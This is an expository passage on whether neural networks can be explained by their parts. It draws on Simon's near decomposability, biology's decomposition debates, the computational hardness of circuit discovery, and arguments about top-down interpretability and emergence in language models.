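In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) described a complex system as one whose many parts interact in a "nonsimple" way. He wrote that the whole is then more than the sum of its parts, but only in the practical sense that its properties aren't trivial to work out from the parts and their laws. Someone could therefore accept reduction in principle and still be what he called a "pragmatic holist".

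He also explained why people can understand many complex systems anyway. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the building has two equal rooms, one with two cubicles at 30° and 20° and the other with two at 16° and 6°. A few hours later, the first room is close to 25° throughout and the second is close to 11°. After several days, the whole building is at about 18°.

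Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently of the others over short periods. Over long periods, the rooms affect each other only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to track how they interact.

The heat flows in this example are linear, since each is proportional to a difference in temperature. If the walls between rooms were as thin as the partitions, the system would still be linear, but it would no longer divide neatly into rooms. A system can be highly nonlinear inside each group of parts and still be nearly decomposable, as long as the links between groups are weak. Near decomposability therefore depends on how strongly the groups affect each other, not on whether the effects add.

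Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny minority of all conceivable systems but very common in nature. He compared two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One has to start again whenever the phone interrupts him. The other builds stable groups of ten parts and loses only the group he is working on. Simon roughly estimated that, with a 1% chance of interruption at each part, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. He argued that evolution similarly favours systems made of stable pieces.

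This argument doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, because training normally adjusts all the weights together instead of assembling finished pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues point to the risk of interference between unrelated tasks as a different reason to expect weak links, but the evidence is still preliminary. Simon accepted that we might be largely unable to understand complex systems without this kind of structure.

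A structure has a description shorter than itself only if it is redundant, meaning that some of it can be worked out from the rest. Simon reduces a grid of 64 letters to 35 symbols by naming the blocks that repeat.

Non-additivity matters here because additivity limits the length of a description. An additive function of 100 on/off parts needs at most 101 numbers, one for each part and a constant. A non-additive function may need as many as 2¹⁰⁰, but it may also need very few, as parity does in the Fourier decomposition. Even an additive function's description is far too long for anyone to remember if it has a billion arbitrary weights.

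Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce a terabyte of weights to a kilobyte of explanation. If someone could, they argue, developers could probably build a much smaller model that did the same job. This is a good argument against a complete description in a paragraph. But one sentence can explain how to find a number in a printed phone book, even though the book's contents can't be reduced to a paragraph. A language model might similarly contain a huge number of facts and a few simple ways of looking them up, but whether it does is an empirical question.

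They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. But people may have failed to write such rules by hand only because the rules were hard to find.

The argument from size also counts against the top-down approach. If no short description captures a model's behaviour, then no short description in terms of honesty or other high-level properties does either. A direction for honesty leaves out rare cases just as a simplified circuit does. Hendrycks and Hiscott can reply that a partial description is enough to control a model, but mechanistic researchers can say the same about their own partial descriptions.

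### Parts that change their jobs

Biologists had these arguments long before anyone applied them to language models. Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, describe two steps scientists often take when studying an unfamiliar system. Decomposition divides what the system does into a few simpler tasks, and localisation identifies the parts that perform them. Scientists usually start by assuming the tasks interact very little, so that they can treat any interaction "additively or perhaps linearly".

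The assumption is often false. Interactions can also make a problem much bigger. To describe ten genes with two versions each, a geneticist needs only ten frequencies if the genes are independent, but must keep track of 1,024 combinations if they are linked.

Localisation can go wrong in an even simpler way. Someone who removes a resistor from a radio and hears it start to hum might conclude that the resistor's function was to suppress humming. The psychologist Richard Gregory used this example to criticise brain research that inferred a region's function from the effects of damaging it. Researchers can make the same mistake when they ablate parts of a neural network.

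Bechtel and Richardson still think it is worth starting with the simple assumption that parts contribute separately, because scientists often learn more when it fails than when it holds. If two parts don't contribute separately, scientists know to look for a connection between them. Researchers found GPT-2's backup heads this way.

Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, go further, arguing that localisation and decomposition define mechanistic explanation and that some explanations in neuroscience use neither. These explanations rely instead on the pattern of connections in the whole network and how its activity changes over time. They conclude that philosophers must either widen the idea of mechanistic explanation or accept that it has exceptions.

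Their case relies on interactions that are spread across the brain and depend on timing and context, a more specific property than nonlinearity. The spread of disease has a similar explanation that is easier to follow. If most people's contacts know each other, but a few links connect distant groups, an infection can travel quickly. Its speed depends on how the links are arranged, which can't be learned by studying each person separately.

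Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, replies that complexity defeats only a crude form of decomposition, which he calls atomism. Atomism holds that each part has a function that scientists can specify with little reference to the rest of the system, and that these functions explain the whole. Burnston agrees that this fails for complex systems. His alternative, contextualism, still explains the whole by its parts, but it describes what a part does in a particular context, including what other parts are doing at the time.

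This seems right. In the AND unit, x controls the output only when y is on. That explanation includes an interaction, but it is still a complete explanation from the parts.

Contextualism can become impractical, though, because a unit that interacts with 99 other on/off units could behave differently in each of 2⁹⁹ contexts. It is useful only if those contexts fall into a manageable number of groups. Burnston's reply therefore shows that an explanation can exist, but not that it will be short.

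### How hard is it to find a circuit?

An explanation can be short but very hard to find. Simon gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. The combination is only ten numbers long, but a burglar who guesses blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar would need about 500.

The lock behaves like an AND unit with ten inputs, since it stays shut even when nine dials are right. But the number of clicks is additive across the dials, so the burglar can work on one dial at a time. Non-additivity can therefore make a search harder by hiding progress.

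In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard it is to find circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, networks made of layers of simple units. They treat each neuron as a part and any set of neurons as a possible circuit. A circuit is sufficient for an input if the network gives the same output when the neurons outside the circuit are removed.

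Adolfi and colleagues prove that, for a single input, finding a sufficient circuit with no more than a given number of neurons is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The problem is harder if the circuit has to work for all possible inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit can then take too long.

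The search is hard even in shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Adolfi and colleagues prove similar results for finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, and for finding a small set whose activity, when copied from another run, reproduces that run's output.

A small example shows how interactions get in the way. Suppose three neurons, a, b and c, are on, and the output is 1 if both a and b are present or if c is present. A researcher removes neurons one at a time and stops just before the output changes:

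| Order of removal | Circuit left | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| a, then c | b and c | b isn't needed |
| c, then a | a and b | Both are needed, but c alone would be smaller |
| a, then b, then c | c | Nothing |

Trying every order is easy with three neurons, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰ possible circuits. If each neuron instead added a fixed amount to a score, and the output were 1 whenever the score passed a threshold, the researcher could keep the largest contributors until the score passed the threshold.

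Additivity doesn't always make the search easy. If the circuit has to reproduce an exact numerical output, the researcher must choose contributions that add up to exactly that number, which is an NP-complete problem.

Adolfi and colleagues also look for easier questions, such as how to find a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a sufficient circuit in which the researcher knows at least one neuron whose removal would break it. All three circuits in the table qualify. Finding one is quick as long as removing all the neurons together changes the output. The researcher can list the neurons in any order and use binary search to find a point in the list where removing one more neuron changes the output. This takes about 20 runs for a million neurons, but the resulting circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

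They suggest that a popular automatic method, which removes components one by one when doing so has little effect, mostly finds circuits of this kind. That would explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts and vary with the method's settings.

Checking for backups is also hard in general, because the researcher has to test combinations of neurons. It is manageable when there are only a few candidate neurons. Ten neurons, for example, have 1,024 combinations, and a computer can try them all.

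These results concern the worst case over all possible networks, and a trained network may be easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far is against it. The main results also treat neurons as the parts and require the circuit to give the same output as the network, so they don't show how hard it is to find approximate circuits made of better parts, such as the subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues used.

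NP-complete problems are also often solvable in practice. Engineers routinely use programs that solve one such problem, satisfiability, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate the circuit search for a single input into it. They write that their findings "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites their work, pursues automatic circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

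### Partial explanations and higher levels

Many interpretability researchers would accept much less than a complete explanation. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, accept attribution graphs that leave part of the behaviour unexplained. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentions decisions that the law requires someone to explain. Explaining one such decision doesn't require explaining everything else the model can do.

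Amodei has also compared the goal of interpretability to an MRI scanner for AI. Hendrycks and Hiscott answer that the comparison supports their side, because MRI shows which areas of the brain are active but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron. That is a fair point about MRI, but doctors who use scans also rely on what biologists have learned about cells.

Bechtel and Richardson give a historical reason for combining the two approaches. In 1842 the chemist Justus Liebig modelled animal nutrition from the chemical composition of food and waste. Food is chemically more complex than waste, so he assumed that animals only break substances down. His model fitted his data, but the physiologist Claude Bernard later showed that animals also build up substances they need. Liebig had worked from the top down, and he couldn't have found his mistake from the inputs and outputs alone.

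Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, say that anyone who claims emergence must at least identify a few coarse-grained variables that predict the system's behaviour and "screen off" the details, so that someone who knows the variables can ignore the weights and the activity of individual units. Engineers, for instance, can use bulk properties such as pressure to predict how water flows, without following its molecules. This standard for higher-level explanations of networks is close to the causal closure that Rosas and colleagues define, but it also requires the description to be compressed.

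By this standard, a sudden improvement isn't enough to establish emergence. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a three-digit addition test on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. These scores alone don't show whether the largest model has any new internal organisation. A computer program may also start working only when the programmer writes the last line, which we wouldn't call emergence.

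They think claims of emergence in language models need particularly careful evidence because training adjusts every weight to fit an enormous amount of text. In a fluid, large-scale order comes from simple parts that are nearly all alike. In a language model, the order might come from the text, and the model might have stored many separate cases without forming a compressed description. So anyone claiming emergence has to describe both the coarse-grained variables and the small-scale mechanisms that produce them.

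One candidate is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which could count as a compressed model of the game. But Krakauer and colleagues cite another study that described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", or collection of rules of thumb. They also see only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to choose legal moves, so they leave the question open.

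Additivity isn't part of their standard, and an additive system can meet it, as a thin gas does when its average energy is enough to predict its temperature. Their standard also makes the top-down argument harder to complete. Hendrycks and Hiscott infer from the complexity of networks that they are best studied at a higher level. Krakauer and colleagues would first ask which higher-level variables make the details unnecessary, and finding those variables means looking inside the network.
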